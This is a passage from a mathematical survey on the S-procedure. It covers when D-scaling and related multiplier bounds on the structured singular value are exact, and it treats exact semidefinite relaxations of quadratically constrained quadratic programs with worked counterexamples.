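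Suppose that all the blocks are full, and split p and q = Mp into parts p₁, …, p_F and q₁, …, q_F to match. A matrix Δᵢ of norm at most 1 with p_i = Δᵢqᵢ exists exactly when ‖pᵢ‖ ≤ ‖qᵢ‖. The inequality is clearly necessary, and if it holds with qᵢ ≠ 0, then Δᵢ = pᵢqᵢ*/‖qᵢ‖² is such a matrix. So μ(M) < 1 if and only if

> no nonzero p satisfies ‖pᵢ‖ ≤ ‖(Mp)ᵢ‖ for every block i.

The condition no longer involves the unknown Δ, only the Hermitian forms gᵢ(p) = ‖(Mp)ᵢ‖² − ‖pᵢ‖². We put it in the usual S-procedure format by making one form the conclusion: if p ≠ 0 and g₁, …, g_(F−1) are all nonnegative at p, then −g_F(p) > 0. F blocks therefore give F − 1 constraints and one objective.

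### D-scaling is the S-procedure

The S-procedure proves this claim by finding positive numbers d₁, …, d_F for which d₁g₁ + … + d_F g_F is negative at every nonzero p. If D is the diagonal matrix that has dᵢ in all the positions of block i, this condition is the matrix inequality

> M*DM − D ≺ 0,

or equivalently ‖D^(1/2)MD^(−1/2)‖ < 1. The smallest norm that one can approach in this way, over all D, is the D-scaling upper bound on μ(M).

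Control engineers usually derive the bound differently. Since D commutes with every admissible Δ, replacing M by D^(1/2)MD^(−1/2) does not change det(I − MΔ), so it does not change μ. The μ of a matrix never exceeds its norm, so μ(M) ≤ ‖D^(1/2)MD^(−1/2)‖.

When M has rank one, the bound is exact for any number of blocks. Let M = xy*, and assume for simplicity that no part xᵢ or yᵢ is zero. Then

> det(I − MΔ) = 1 − (y₁*Δ₁x₁ + … + y_F*Δ_F x_F).

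If every block has norm at most r, the maximum of the sum in brackets is r(‖x₁‖‖y₁‖ + … + ‖x_F‖‖y_F‖), so μ(M) = ‖x₁‖‖y₁‖ + … + ‖x_F‖‖y_F‖. The scaled norm, ‖D^(1/2)x‖·‖D^(−1/2)y‖, equals μ(M) when dᵢ = ‖yᵢ‖/‖xᵢ‖. Young first proved that the bound is exact for rank-one matrices under any block structure, including one with real parameters. Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997) shorten his proof to a few lines in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ and on the Losslessness of (D,G) Scaling*.

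### Up to three blocks

With three full blocks, D-scaling is exact for every M, because three Hermitian forms have a convex joint range in every dimension. Suppose μ(M) < 1. For some c slightly above 1, μ(cM) = cμ(M) is still below 1, so no nonzero p makes all three forms

> hᵢ(p) = c²‖(Mp)ᵢ‖² − ‖pᵢ‖²

nonnegative. Their joint range is a convex cone. It is also closed, because the forms have no common zero besides the origin. It does not meet the triangle of nonnegative vectors whose entries add up to 1, so a plane through the origin separates them, with the triangle strictly on one side. Let (d₁, d₂, d₃) be the plane's normal vector, pointing towards the triangle. The corners of the triangle show that every dᵢ is positive, and d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + d₃h₃ is never positive. Hence M*DM ⪯ D/c² ≺ D. The small margin in c does the work that the Slater condition does elsewhere.

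Doyle's original work covered full blocks. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, extended it to structures with S repeated scalar blocks and F full blocks. D-scaling is exact for every M with a given structure if and only if

> 2S + F ≤ 3.

The rule allows up to three full blocks, one repeated scalar block, or one block of each type. A complex scalar that occurs only once counts as a full 1 × 1 block.

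A repeated scalar counts more than a full block toward the limit on the number of blocks because it imposes more constraints. The equation pᵢ = δqᵢ has a solution with |δ| ≤ 1 exactly when the matrix inequality qᵢqᵢ* − pᵢpᵢ* ⪰ 0 holds. The multiplier for this inequality is a positive definite matrix Dᵢ, whereas the multiplier for a full block is a single number dᵢ. The convexity of three Hermitian forms therefore does not cover one repeated scalar together with one full block, which needs a separate proof.

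An unknown full block can also appear several times, as in the models of fluid flow that Mushtaq and colleagues study. Earlier analyses treated the copies as independent because the standard software had no other option, which made the bounds larger than necessary. The scalings for repeated copies can mix corresponding coordinates of different copies, because such mixing commutes with Δ.

### A four-block counterexample

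For four blocks, Morton and Doyle gave the classic counterexample, and Troeng (2020), in *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds*, presents essentially the same one in a convenient form. Multiplied out, 4M has the entries

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 + i |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 + i | 2 + i |
| 3 | i | 1 − i | 0 | 1 + 2i |
| 4 | −1 − i | 2 + i | 2 − i | 0 |

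and the four blocks are complex numbers δ₁, …, δ₄. Since M has rank two and a zero diagonal, det(I − MΔ) contains only a constant and products of two δ's. It vanishes when

> δ₁δ₂ + iδ₁δ₃ − 2iδ₁δ₄ + 2δ₂δ₃ + (3 + 4i)δ₂δ₄ + (4 + 3i)δ₃δ₄ = 16.

The moduli of the coefficients are 1, 1, 2, 2, 5 and 5, which add up to 16. If every |δᵢ| is at most 1, the equation can hold only if every term is a positive real number and every |δᵢ| is 1. For the first four terms, this means δ₁δ₂ = 1, δ₁δ₃ = −i, δ₁δ₄ = i and δ₂δ₃ = 1. Hence δ₁² = −i and δ₂δ₄ = −1, which makes the fifth term −(3 + 4i), not a positive real number. So no Δ of norm 1 makes the loop singular, and μ(M) < 1. The largest modulus that the left-hand side attains with |δᵢ| ≤ 1 is 4 + 4√5, about 12.94, so μ(M) = √(12.94/16), or about 0.90.

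D-scaling, however, gives exactly 1. Consider the vectors

> v₁ = ½(0, 1, 1, 1 − i) and v₂ = ½(1, −1, −i, 1),

which M maps to

> Mv₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and Mv₂ = ½(0, 1, i, −1 − i).

In each coordinate, the squared moduli of v₁ and v₂ have the same sum as those of Mv₁ and Mv₂. The sums in the four coordinates are 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. Hence gᵢ(v₁) + gᵢ(v₂) = 0 for every i, and no weighted sum of the gᵢ can be negative at both vectors. The bound is therefore at least 1, and since it is at most ‖M‖ = 1, it equals 1.

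The matrix v₁v₁* + v₂v₂* is thus a relaxed counterexample of rank two. The first three forms reduce to multiples of |η₁|² − |η₂|², Re(η̄₁η₂) and Im(η̄₁η₂) on the combinations η₁v₁ + η₂v₂. These are the three constraint forms of the earlier lossy example in two complex variables.

If M is real, the limit rises to five full complex blocks. The forms gᵢ then have real matrices, so the real and imaginary parts of a complex vector p act as two independent real vectors, which allows four constraints besides the objective. Troeng proves the result this way and gives a real 6 × 6 matrix for which six blocks fail. In that example, the equations for the relaxed counterexample lead to multiples of the 3 × 3 identity matrix, which has rank three, while a complex vector can only give rank two or less. If the entries of M are also nonnegative, D-scaling is exact for any number of full or repeated scalar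 blocks.

In general, the bound can be arbitrarily poor. Treil shows in *The Gap Between Complex Structured Singular Value µ and Its Upper Bound Is Infinite* that, for diagonal Δ, no constant limits the ratio of the bound to μ for matrices of all sizes. Megretski (1993) proves in *On the gap between structured singular values and their upper bounds* that this ratio grows at most linearly with the number of blocks. Packard and Doyle report that in practice the bound is usually close to μ for full complex blocks, but this observation comes from problems engineers had tried and does not guarantee that the bound will be close for others.

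### Real parameters

Many uncertain quantities, such as a mass or a spring constant, are real. A real repeated scalar block is δI with δ between −1 and 1. If pᵢ = δqᵢ, then pᵢ*Gqᵢ is real for every Hermitian matrix G, which adds equality constraints to the constraints of the complex case. The multipliers for these equalities form a Hermitian matrix G, which can have any sign because the constraints are equalities. The resulting upper bound on μ is called (D,G)-scaling.

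Meinsma and colleagues prove that this bound is exact for every M if and only if

> 2(S_r + S_c) + F ≤ 3,

where S_r and S_c are the numbers of real and complex repeated scalar blocks. A real scalar uses up two units even if it occurs only once. The new exact case with more than one block is one real scalar block together with one full complex block.

To prove it, they decompose the relaxed counterexample. For the real block, p₁ = δq₁ with −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1 exactly when (q₁ − p₁)(q₁ + p₁)* is Hermitian and positive semidefinite. Let A and B be the matrices that take p to q₁ − p₁ and to q₁ + p₁. A relaxed counterexample X then makes AXB* Hermitian and positive semidefinite. Write X = VV*, where V has full column rank. In the main case, AV = BVQ for some positive definite Hermitian matrix Q. (In the other cases one can split off vectors at which AV or BV vanishes.) Diagonalise Q as UΛU* with U unitary,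 and let x₁, …, xᵣ be the columns of VU. These vectors satisfy

> X = x₁x₁* + … + xᵣxᵣ* and Axₖ = λₖBxₖ with λₖ > 0.

Each xₖ therefore satisfies the real block's constraint with δ = (1 − λₖ)/(1 + λₖ). The sum of the full block's quadratic form over the xₖ is nonnegative, so the form is nonnegative for at least one xₖ, and that vector makes the loop singular.

With a second full block, the last step fails, because one xₖ may satisfy one full block's constraint and a different xₖ the other's. For the structure with one real scalar δ₁ and two complex scalars δ₂ and δ₃, Meinsma and colleagues give the matrix with rows (0, 1, i), (i, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The loop is singular when

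> δ₂δ₃ + iδ₁δ₂ + iδ₁δ₃ = 1.

If δ₁ could be complex, δ₁ = −i/√3 and δ₂ = δ₃ = 1/√3 would solve this equation, giving μ = √3. With δ₁ real, every solution has some |δᵢ| of at least 1, because

> |1 − iδ₁δ₃|² − |iδ₁ + δ₃|² = (1 − δ₁²)(1 − |δ₃|²),

so |δ₂| cannot be below 1 while |δ₁| ≤ 1 and |δ₃| < 1. Thus μ = 1, but the (D,G) bound is still √3, which means that the multipliers in G bring no improvement here over treating δ₁ as complex. Fu and Barabanov (1997), in *Improved Upper Bounds for the Mixed Structured Singular Value*, construct computable bounds from a larger set of multipliers that are never worse than (D,G)-scaling.

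### Delaying one signal past another

So far Δ has been a fixed matrix at each frequency. Now let the blocks be operators that act on entire signals, with behaviour that may change over time. The signals are square-integrable functions on [0, ∞), and M is a stable, time-invariant linear system that starts from rest. An operator Δᵢ of norm at most 1 that takes qᵢ to pᵢ exists when pᵢ has no more energy than qᵢ. The constraint functions are now the integrals

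> gᵢ(p) = ∫ (|(Mp)ᵢ(t)|² − |pᵢ(t)|²) dt.

For quadratic integrals of this type, the S-procedure is lossless with any finite number of constraints if the usual Slater condition holds. Megretski and Treil proved this in 1990, and Yakubovich extended it to a wider class of functionals. The argument is short and works for both real and complex signals.

Take two signals p and r, and delay r by T seconds, filling the gap with zeros. Call the result r_T. Because M is time-invariant and starts from rest, delaying its input only delays its output, so gᵢ(r_T) = gᵢ(r). For the sum of the two signals,

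> gᵢ(p + r_T) = gᵢ(p) + gᵢ(r) + a cross term.

The cross term is twice the real part of the inner product of r_T with a fixed square-integrable function that depends only on p. Since r_T is zero before time T, only the part of that function after time T contributes, and the energy of this part tends to zero as T grows. The cross term therefore also tends to zero, for all the gᵢ at once.

Applying this to √λ·p and √(1 − λ)·r shows that the values λgᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)gᵢ(r) are limits of attained values, so the closure of the joint range is convex. This is enough for the separating-plane argument. If the implication is true, the joint range does not intersect the open set where the objective is negative and all the constraints are strictly positive. Because that set is open, the closure of the joint range does not intersect it either.

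In terms of copies, an infinite time axis has room for as many nearly independent copies of the variable as one likes, placed far apart in time. The original problem is then, up to a limit, its own relaxation. The two-variable lossy example from the first section shows the effect. Let x and y be signals, and replace each of its three forms by an integral, so that the question is whether

> ∫ y(2x − y) dt ≥ 0 and ∫ (y − x)(3x − y) dt ≥ 0 imply ∫ (y − x)(2x − y) dt ≥ 0.

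Let (x, y) equal (1, 1) during the first second, (1, 2) during the second, (0, 1) during the third, and zero afterwards. Both constraint integrals are 0 and the last integral is −1. The implication is true for vectors but false for signals, so no choice of multipliers can prove it for signals.

Yakubovich's generalisation keeps only the two properties that the argument uses. For some sequence of operators T₁, T₂, …, the inner product of Tₖp with any fixed r must tend to zero, and gᵢ(Tₖp) must tend to gᵢ(p) for every i. The Tₖ must also map the class of signals under study, such as the solutions of a differential equation that start from rest, into itself. Delays with these properties do not exist on a bounded time interval, so among neural networks, only recurrent ones that run without a time limit are candidates for this argument.

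Fradkov allows the constraints to be matrix inequalities, with positive semidefinite matrices as multipliers. One application concerns a controllable linear system with state x and the constraint

> ∫ ẋẋ' dt ⪯ ω̄² ∫ xx' dt,

which limits how fast the state moves. A quadratic integral inequality holds for all such motions from rest exactly when the corresponding frequency inequality holds for |ω| ≤ ω̄. An engineer can thus restrict a stability analysis to slow signals without losing exactness.

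### Which scaling is exact for which blocks

Weighting the integrals gᵢ with numbers dᵢ and passing to frequencies gives the condition

> M(iω)*DM(iω) ≺ D for every ω, with a margin that does not shrink to zero,

in which D is the same at all frequencies. Shamma's theorem (1994) says that this condition is necessary and sufficient for robust stability when the blocks are arbitrary time-varying operators of norm at most 1, whatever their number. Megretski's multiloop generalisation of the circle criterion (1993) gives a necessary and sufficient stability condition of the same type. The classical circle criterion treats a single feedback element whose graph lies between two straight lines.

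Replacing each unknown number in Δ with an operator on square-summable sequences gives a version of μ that equals the D-scaling bound for every constant matrix M and every block structure. In *Bounded Real Lemma and Structured Singular Value Versus Diagonal Scaling*, Ball, Groenewald and ter Horst (2014) trace this theorem to Paganini's dissertation and extend it to repeated full blocks and non-square blocks.

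The four-block example shows what the additional freedom allows. Let p be v₁ at the first time step and v₂ at the second, so that Mp is Mv₁ followed by Mv₂. In each coordinate, Mp and p have the same total energy over the two steps, so an operator of norm 1 maps Mp to p in that coordinate. The loop is therefore singular at norm 1, as the D-scaling bound indicates. In the first coordinate, Mp is (1/2, 0) and p is (0, 1/2), so the first block delays its input by one step. The fourth block cannot be a physical component, because its output in the first step has more energy than its input up to then. The stability theorems therefore need an extra construction that produces causal blocks, whose output depends only on past and present input.

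When the blocks are time-invariant, D can differ at each frequency, which gives a smaller but not always exact bound. Poolla and Tikku showed in 1995 that this frequency-dependent bound is exact for blocks that vary arbitrarily slowly. The bound is not too pessimistic under any positive limit on the rate of variation, however small, and the restriction to three blocks applies only when the blocks do not vary at all.

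| Full blocks | D | Exact for |
|---|---|---|
| time-invariant | chosen at each frequency | up to three blocks |
| arbitrarily slowly varying | chosen at each frequency | any number |
| arbitrarily time-varying | the same at all frequencies | any number |

The D-scaling bounds are thus exact for larger sets of perturbations. They can be pessimistic if the engineer believes that the components are truly constant.

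### Lossless sets

Repeated scalars and matrix-valued constraints have whole families of multipliers, not just one number per constraint. Iwasaki, Meinsma and Fu found in 2000 a condition on such families that guarantees exactness. Massera, Terra and Wolf (2018) restate it in *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties*. In the sign convention used here, a set 𝒢 of symmetric matrices is a lossless set if

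- 𝒢 is convex;
- 𝒢 contains every positive multiple of each of its members;
- every nonzero X ⪰ 0 with ⟨G, X⟩ ≥ 0 for all G in 𝒢 is a sum of matrices xx' whose vectors x satisfy x'Gx ≥ 0 for all G in 𝒢.

For such a set 𝒢 and any symmetric matrix F, some G in 𝒢 satisfies F − G ≻ 0 if and only if x'Fx > 0 for every nonzero x that satisfies x'Gx ≥ 0 for all G in 𝒢.

Only one direction needs an argument. If no G works, a separating plane gives a nonzero X ⪰ 0 with ⟨F − G, X⟩ ≤ 0 for every G in 𝒢. Scaling G up shows that ⟨G, X⟩ ≥ 0, and scaling it down towards zero shows that ⟨F, X⟩ ≤ 0. By the third condition, X is a sum of terms xx' whose vectors x all satisfy the constraints. The values x'Fx sum to ⟨F, X⟩ ≤ 0, so they cannot all be positive, and at least one of the vectors is a counterexample.

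The third condition does not involve F, so one decomposition theorem covers every objective. For one real constraint, Sturm and Zhang's decomposition shows that the multiples τG with τ > 0 form a lossless set. Huang and Zhang's theorem gives the corresponding result for two Hermitian constraints. For a real scalar block, the set contains matrix multipliers, and the decomposition appears in the proof of Meinsma and colleagues.

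Massera and colleagues claim that the multipliers for any number of norm-bounded real blocks form a lossless set, but Troeng gives a counterexample with three scalar blocks. On a plane, its three constraint forms reduce to ½(x² − y²), −¼(x² − y²) + √2xy and −¼(x² − y²) − √2xy. These sum to zero, so they can all be nonnegative only where they are all zero, which happens only at the origin. Yet all three have the value zero on the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which therefore has no decomposition of the required type. For real M with one or two full blocks, by contrast, Troeng shows that at least one of the smallest perturbations that make the loop singular is real.

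### The full-block S-procedure

The full-block S-procedure, due to Scherer, takes the largest possible family of multipliers. Let V be any closed and bounded set of matrices Δ. It need not be convex, and it can encode block structure, real parameters or dependencies between them. The test looks for a Hermitian form π(q, p) on pairs of vectors such that

> π(q, Δq) ≥ 0 for every q and every Δ in V, and π(Mp, p) < 0 for every nonzero p.

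If such a π exists, no loop with Δ in V is singular, because a nonzero solution of q = Mp and p = Δq would give π(q, p) both signs. Conversely, if no loop with Δ in V is singular, a suitable π always exists. For small γ > 0, take

> π(q, p) = |q − Mp|² − γ(|q|² + |p|²).

At q = Mp the first term vanishes and π is negative. At p = Δq the first term is |(I − MΔ)q|², which is at least a fixed positive multiple of |q|² because V is closed and bounded, so π is nonnegative when γ is small enough. The test is therefore exact for every V, with any number of blocks, and the proof needs no convexity theorem.

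The condition on π(Mp, p) is a single matrix inequality, but the condition on π(q, Δq) is a separate matrix inequality for each of the infinitely many Δ in V. For the π just constructed, checking them all amounts to checking that I − MΔ is nonsingular for every Δ in V, which was the original problem. Since computing μ is NP-hard, we cannot expect an efficient method that works in general.

One therefore searches only among forms π for which the infinite family follows from finitely many matrix inequalities, as Holicki and Scherer (2022) explain in *A Dynamic S-Procedure for Dynamic Uncertainties*. D-scaling uses π(q, p) = q*Dq − p*Dp. If D commutes with the block structure and every block has norm at most 1, then π(q, Δq) ≥ 0 holds, and the other condition becomes M*DM ≺ D. The 2S + F ≤ 3 rule is the condition under which searching only D-scalings is as good as searching all forms π.

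If V is the convex hull of finitely many matrices, we can use a larger family of forms π, provided that π(0, p) ≤ 0 for every p. This condition makes π(q, Δq) concave in Δ for each fixed q, so it is nonnegative on all of V if it is nonnegative at the corners. Finitely many matrix inequalities then replace infinitely many, although k independent real parameters, each in its own interval, give 2ᵏ corners. The condition on π(0, p) may also exclude the only forms that would work.

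If V is the set of all matrices that satisfy one quadratic matrix inequality, the S-procedure is lossless, because the positive multiples of a single form are enough. Szabó's *S-procedure* (2014) extends this one-block result to operators between infinite-dimensional spaces, under mild technical conditions.

For systems that evolve in time, Holicki and Scherer combine the form π with a quadratic Lyapunov function. A constant π can then be pessimistic if Δ is known to be time-invariant, for the same reason that a constant D is. So they let π depend on frequency through a filter chosen in advance. For a single repeated scalar block whose frequency response lies in a given disk or half-plane, the test becomes exact if the filter generates a rich enough family of multipliers.

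## Many constraints with special signs, diagonal matrices or linear inequalities

For problems in finitely many real variables, most of the theorems so far allow only a few independent quadratic inequalities. When the matrix entries have suitable signs, any number is allowed, because the square roots of the diagonal entries of a solution to the relaxed problem then give a solution to the original one.

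### Nonpositive off-diagonal entries

In 2003, Kim and Kojima studied the problem of minimising x'Fx subject to x'Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m. They proved that its SDP relaxation is exact if F and all the Aᵢ have no positive off-diagonal entries. Symmetric matrices of this kind are called Z-matrices. The diagonal entries, the bounds bᵢ and the number of constraints can be arbitrary.

For the proof, let X be any matrix that satisfies the relaxed constraints, and let x be the vector with entries xⱼ = √Xⱼⱼ. Since X ⪰ 0, its 2 × 2 minors are nonnegative, so Xⱼₖ ≤ xⱼxₖ. Multiplying by a nonpositive entry reverses this inequality, and the diagonal terms of X and xx' are equal. Hence

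> x'Ax ≤ ⟨A, X⟩ for every A whose off-diagonal entries are nonpositive.

So x satisfies all the original constraints, and its objective value is no higher than that of X. In the S-procedure, the constraint functions are gᵢ(x) = bᵢ − x'Aᵢx, which reverses the signs, so the matrices of the gᵢ must have nonnegative off-diagonal entries and F must have nonpositive ones. If these sign conditions and the Slater condition hold, multipliers exist whenever the implication is true.

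Linear terms are allowed, but their coefficients must be nonpositive in the objective and in every "≤" constraint, because after homogenisation the coordinate t has the diagonal entry 1, whose square root is 1. An equality is a pair of opposite inequalities, so it meets the condition only if its matrix is diagonal and it has no linear term.

If X is a sum of r matrices xₖxₖ', the j-th entry of the new vector is the length of the vector formed by the j-th entries of x₁, …, xᵣ. So if an implication with these signs holds for one copy of the variable, it holds for any number of copies. By the same inequality, every point in the convex hull of the joint range belongs to the upper image, so the upper image is convex. Nguyen and colleagues credit this convexity result to Jeyakumar, Lee and Li.

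The proof uses only the 2 × 2 minors of X, so the relaxation is still exact if we loosen it to require only that these minors and the diagonal entries be nonnegative. The looser relaxation is a second-order cone program, which usually takes less computation to solve than a semidefinite program.

### Sign patterns on a graph

Replacing some variables by their negatives can give the matrices the required signs. Whether this works depends on a graph with a vertex for each variable, including t if there are linear terms, and an edge between two vertices if F or some Aᵢ has a nonzero entry in the corresponding position. If no two of the matrices have entries of opposite sign in the same position, each edge is either positive or negative. Sojoudi and Lavaei's theorem then guarantees an exact relaxation if every cycle contains an even number of positive edges.

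This condition is exactly what the change of signs requires. Two variables joined by a positive edge must receive opposite signs, and two joined by a negative edge must receive the same sign. Starting from any vertex, one can assign signs along the edges, and a conflict arises only on a cycle with an odd number of positive edges. *Extending Exact Convex Relaxations of Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs* (2025) lists three cases in which the condition holds:

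- all edges are negative, on any graph;
- the graph is a forest, meaning that it has no cycles, and each edge has either sign;
- all edges are positive and the graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices fall into two groups with no edges inside a group.

For a three-variable example, take the claim that

> if x₂x₃ ≤ −1, x₁x₃ ≤ −1 and x₃² ≤ 1, then x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ ≥ 1.

The four matrices are linearly independent, so the theorems on three forms do not apply. The graph is a triangle with two positive edges, both at x₃, and one negative edge. Replacing x₃ by −x₃ makes all the edges negative, and (3, 3, −1/2) satisfies the constraints strictly, so multipliers must exist. All three equal 1:

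> x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ − 1 = (−1 − x₂x₃) + (−1 − x₁x₃) + (1 − x₃²) + ½[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ + x₃)² + (x₁ + x₃)²].

In this example, the square-root construction starts from the matrix with rows (2, 1, −1), (1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which is positive definite and satisfies the relaxed constraints. The objective equals 3 there. Taking the square roots of the diagonal entries and changing the sign of the third gives the vector (√2, √2, −1), which satisfies the original constraints and lowers the objective to 2.

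The same constraints also imply x₁x₂ ≥ 1. For this objective all three edges are positive, and no multipliers exist, because a certificate would require a positive semidefinite form with an x₁x₂ term but no x₁² term. A certificate can still exist when the number of positive edges is odd. For example, the constraints also imply x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂ ≥ 3, which has the same triangle of positive edges, and setting all three multipliers to 3 proves it.

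If the graph is a tree, the relaxation can be exact even when different matrices have opposite signs in the same position. Suppose the relaxation has an optimal solution X and optimal multipliers exist. The multipliers give a matrix Y ⪰ 0 with ⟨Y, X⟩ = 0. If Y has a nonzero entry for every edge of the tree, its rank is at least n − 1, so the rank of X is at most one. *Exact SDP relaxations of quadratically constrained quadratic programs with forest structures* (2020) therefore uses at most n − 1 tests, one per edge, to check whether any multipliers can produce a zero in that edge's position. If all the entries for an edge have the same sign, a small change in the objective rules out such a zero, which gives another proof of the forest case.

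Problems whose relaxations are exact for every choice of the bounds bᵢ can be combined. Kojima, Kim and Arima (2026), in *Separable QCQPs and Their Exact SDP Relaxations*, divide the variables into groups and assume that the objective and every constraint function are sums of one function per group. They prove that the whole relaxation is exact if it has an optimal solution and if the relaxation for each group is exact whenever its value is finite. This follows because the upper image of the whole problem is the sum of the groups' upper images, and a sum of convex sets is convex. One group can therefore satisfy the sign condition while another has convex functions, however many constraints link them. The sign condition does not involve the bounds, and *Local-to-Global Exactness of SDP Relaxations for Sparse QCQPs* (2026) also uses this to build exact relaxations of large sparse problems from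 small ones.

### Nonnegative matrices and positive systems

D-scaling gives the exact structured singular value when M has nonnegative entries, because the square-root argument applies here too. For full blocks, μ(M) < 1 means that no nonzero p makes all the forms gᵢ(p) = ‖(Mp)ᵢ‖² − ‖pᵢ‖² nonnegative. The first term of gᵢ has only nonnegative coefficients, and the second has no products of different variables. So the matrices of all the gᵢ have nonnegative off-diagonal entries, for any number of blocks.

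If no D-scaling proves that μ(M) < 1, some nonzero X ⪰ 0 makes all the relaxed values nonnegative. The square roots of the diagonal entries of X form a nonzero vector p at which all the gᵢ are nonnegative, so μ(M) ≥ 1. Colombino and Smith (2015) prove the theorem this way in *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability*. Since p and Mp have nonnegative entries, the perturbation that makes the loop singular can also be real and nonnegative.

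They then extend the result to repeated scalars and real parameters. For a matrix with nonnegative entries, replacing the entries of Δ by their moduli cannot lower the spectral radius of MΔ, and it does not raise the norm of Δ, because each full block can be taken to have rank one. Raising all the scalar blocks to the largest modulus among them cannot lower the spectral radius either. So μ(M) is the same whether the scalars are real or complex, repeated or independent. The bound is not exact for the 3 × 3 matrix of Meinsma and colleagues, but it becomes exact when the matrix's entries are replaced by their moduli. The new matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its norm is 2, and setting every δᵢ to 1/2 makes the loop singular, so μ = 2 and D = I is already optimal.

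For a system that evolves in time, the usual test requires a computation at every frequency. Colombino and Smith need only the frequency zero if the system is positively dominated, which means that each entry of M(iω) has its largest modulus at ω = 0 and is nonnegative there. Every stable system whose output is nonnegative for all nonnegative inputs has this property. So do some systems whose response to an impulse changes sign, such as an oscillator with enough damping. Their theorem is

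> sup over ω of μ(M(iω)) = inf over D of ‖D^(1/2)M(0)D^(−1/2)‖.

The infimum is over the diagonal scalings D with one positive number for each full block and for each coordinate of the scalar blocks. Scaling by any such D multiplies each entry of M(iω) by a positive constant, so the largest norm still occurs at ω = 0. One D therefore works at all frequencies. By Shamma's theorem, the loop then also stays stable when the full blocks vary arbitrarily over time, so for these systems it doesn't matter whether the blocks are constant.

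Colombino and Smith apply the test to the Foschini–Miljanic algorithm, in which each transmitter in a wireless network adjusts its power according to the interference at its receiver. Interference gains are nonnegative, so the system is positive. A single matrix inequality then determines whether the algorithm stays stable for all interference gains in a given uncertainty set. Delays do not affect the result, because they leave M(0) and the moduli of the entries of M(iω) unchanged.

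### Constraints that are diagonal in the same coordinates

If the objective and constraint matrices are all diagonal and there are no linear terms, the problem is linear in the squares sⱼ = xⱼ². Linear programming duality then gives the multipliers for any number of constraints, as long as some point satisfies them all, so the Slater condition is unnecessary.

A change of coordinates x = Sw replaces each matrix A by S'AS. Several matrices are jointly diagonalisable if one invertible S makes all of them diagonal. If some linear combination of them is definite, we can choose coordinates in which that combination is the identity. A rotation can then make all the matrices diagonal exactly when they commute in these coordinates. Any two matrices with a definite combination meet this condition, but three or more usually do not.

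The objective can have linear terms. Suppose f is the sum of fⱼwⱼ² + 2cⱼwⱼ over j and the constraints involve only the squares sⱼ = wⱼ². The best sign for wⱼ is then opposite to that of cⱼ, so the objective becomes the sum of fⱼsⱼ − 2|cⱼ|√sⱼ, which is convex in s. Ben-Tal and Teboulle used this in 1996 to solve problems with one two-sided constraint l ≤ x'Gx ≤ u.

Chancelier and De Lara (2026), in *Conditional Infimum, Hidden Convexity and S-Procedure*, allow an objective that is not diagonal. They call q(w) = w'Λw + δ'w block-signed if there are signs εⱼ = ±1 such that

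> εⱼδⱼ ≤ 0 for every j, and εⱼεₖΛⱼₖ ≤ 0 for all j ≠ k.

Sorting the variables by sign then divides Λ into blocks, with nonpositive off-diagonal entries within each group and nonnegative entries between the groups. Let h(s) be the minimum of q(w) over all w with wⱼ² = sⱼ for every j. Chancelier and De Lara prove that h is convex if and only if q is block-signed, in which case

> h(s) = Σⱼ Λⱼⱼsⱼ − Σⱼ≠ₖ |Λⱼₖ|√(sⱼsₖ) − Σⱼ |δⱼ|√sⱼ.

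So the problem becomes convex in s if a single change of coordinates and shift of the origin makes all the constraint functions diagonal, with no linear terms, and the objective block-signed. A solution s then gives the minimiser wⱼ = εⱼ√sⱼ. The constraints can be equalities or inequalities in either direction. The objective can also include a convex function of the constraint functions' values, such as the penalty |w|ᵖ with p > 2, which is a convex function of |w|².

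Chancelier and De Lara write that, as far as they know, all earlier results also required a diagonal objective. However, Sojoudi and Lavaei's theorem already shows that the SDP relaxation is exact in the block-signed case. Diagonal constraints add no edges to the graph, so only the signs in the objective matter, and the objective is block-signed exactly when every cycle has an even number of positive edges.

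For constraints that fix the square of every variable, the sign condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the relaxation to be exact at every s. Sojoudi and Lavaei's theorem does not prove necessity, but it follows from convexity. The optimal value of the relaxation is a convex function of s, while h is not convex if q is not block-signed, so the two must differ for some s.

A later proposition in the same paper replaces the sign condition with positive diagonal entries in the matrix of the objective, but this is not enough. Let

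> f = 0.8(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²) + 2(u₁u₂ + u₂u₃ + u₃u₁),

with the constraints u₁² ≥ u₂², u₂² ≥ u₃² and u₃² ≥ u₁². They force the three squares to be equal. If the squares are 1, f is either 0.4 or 8.4, so f ≥ 0 follows. The matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere gives all three constraints the value 0 and f the value −1.2, so no multipliers exist.

Chancelier and De Lara also apply their theorem to the weighted max-cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between them is as large as possible. Setting wⱼ = 1 for vertices in one group and wⱼ = −1 for those in the other gives the constraints wⱼ² = 1. If the weight matrix is block-signed, its two groups of variables solve the problem, because dividing the vertices this way cuts every edge of positive weight and none of negative weight. Finding the groups takes time proportional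 to the number of vertices plus the number of edges.

In their example of a matrix that is not block-signed, edges 12 and 34 have weight 1 and edges 13 and 14 have weight −1. Any division that cuts both positive edges also cuts a negative one, so the maximum is 1, whereas the relaxation gives 5/4.

Without a common shift, the S-procedure can be lossy even when all the matrices are diagonal. This happens in Yuan's example from the section on complex variables, where the two constraints are discs with different centres, so no single shift removes both linear terms. A shift can remove a linear term in a given coordinate only if the constraint's matrix has a nonzero diagonal entry there. Linear inequalities such as x₁ ≥ 0 have no quadratic terms, so they never meet the common-shift requirement.

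### One ball and several linear inequalities

Jeyakumar and Li's theorem (2014) covers linear inequalities if the only other constraint is a ball. The problem is to minimise f(x) = x'Ax + a'x subject to

> |x − x₀|² ≤ α and bᵢ'x ≤ βᵢ for i = 2, …, m.

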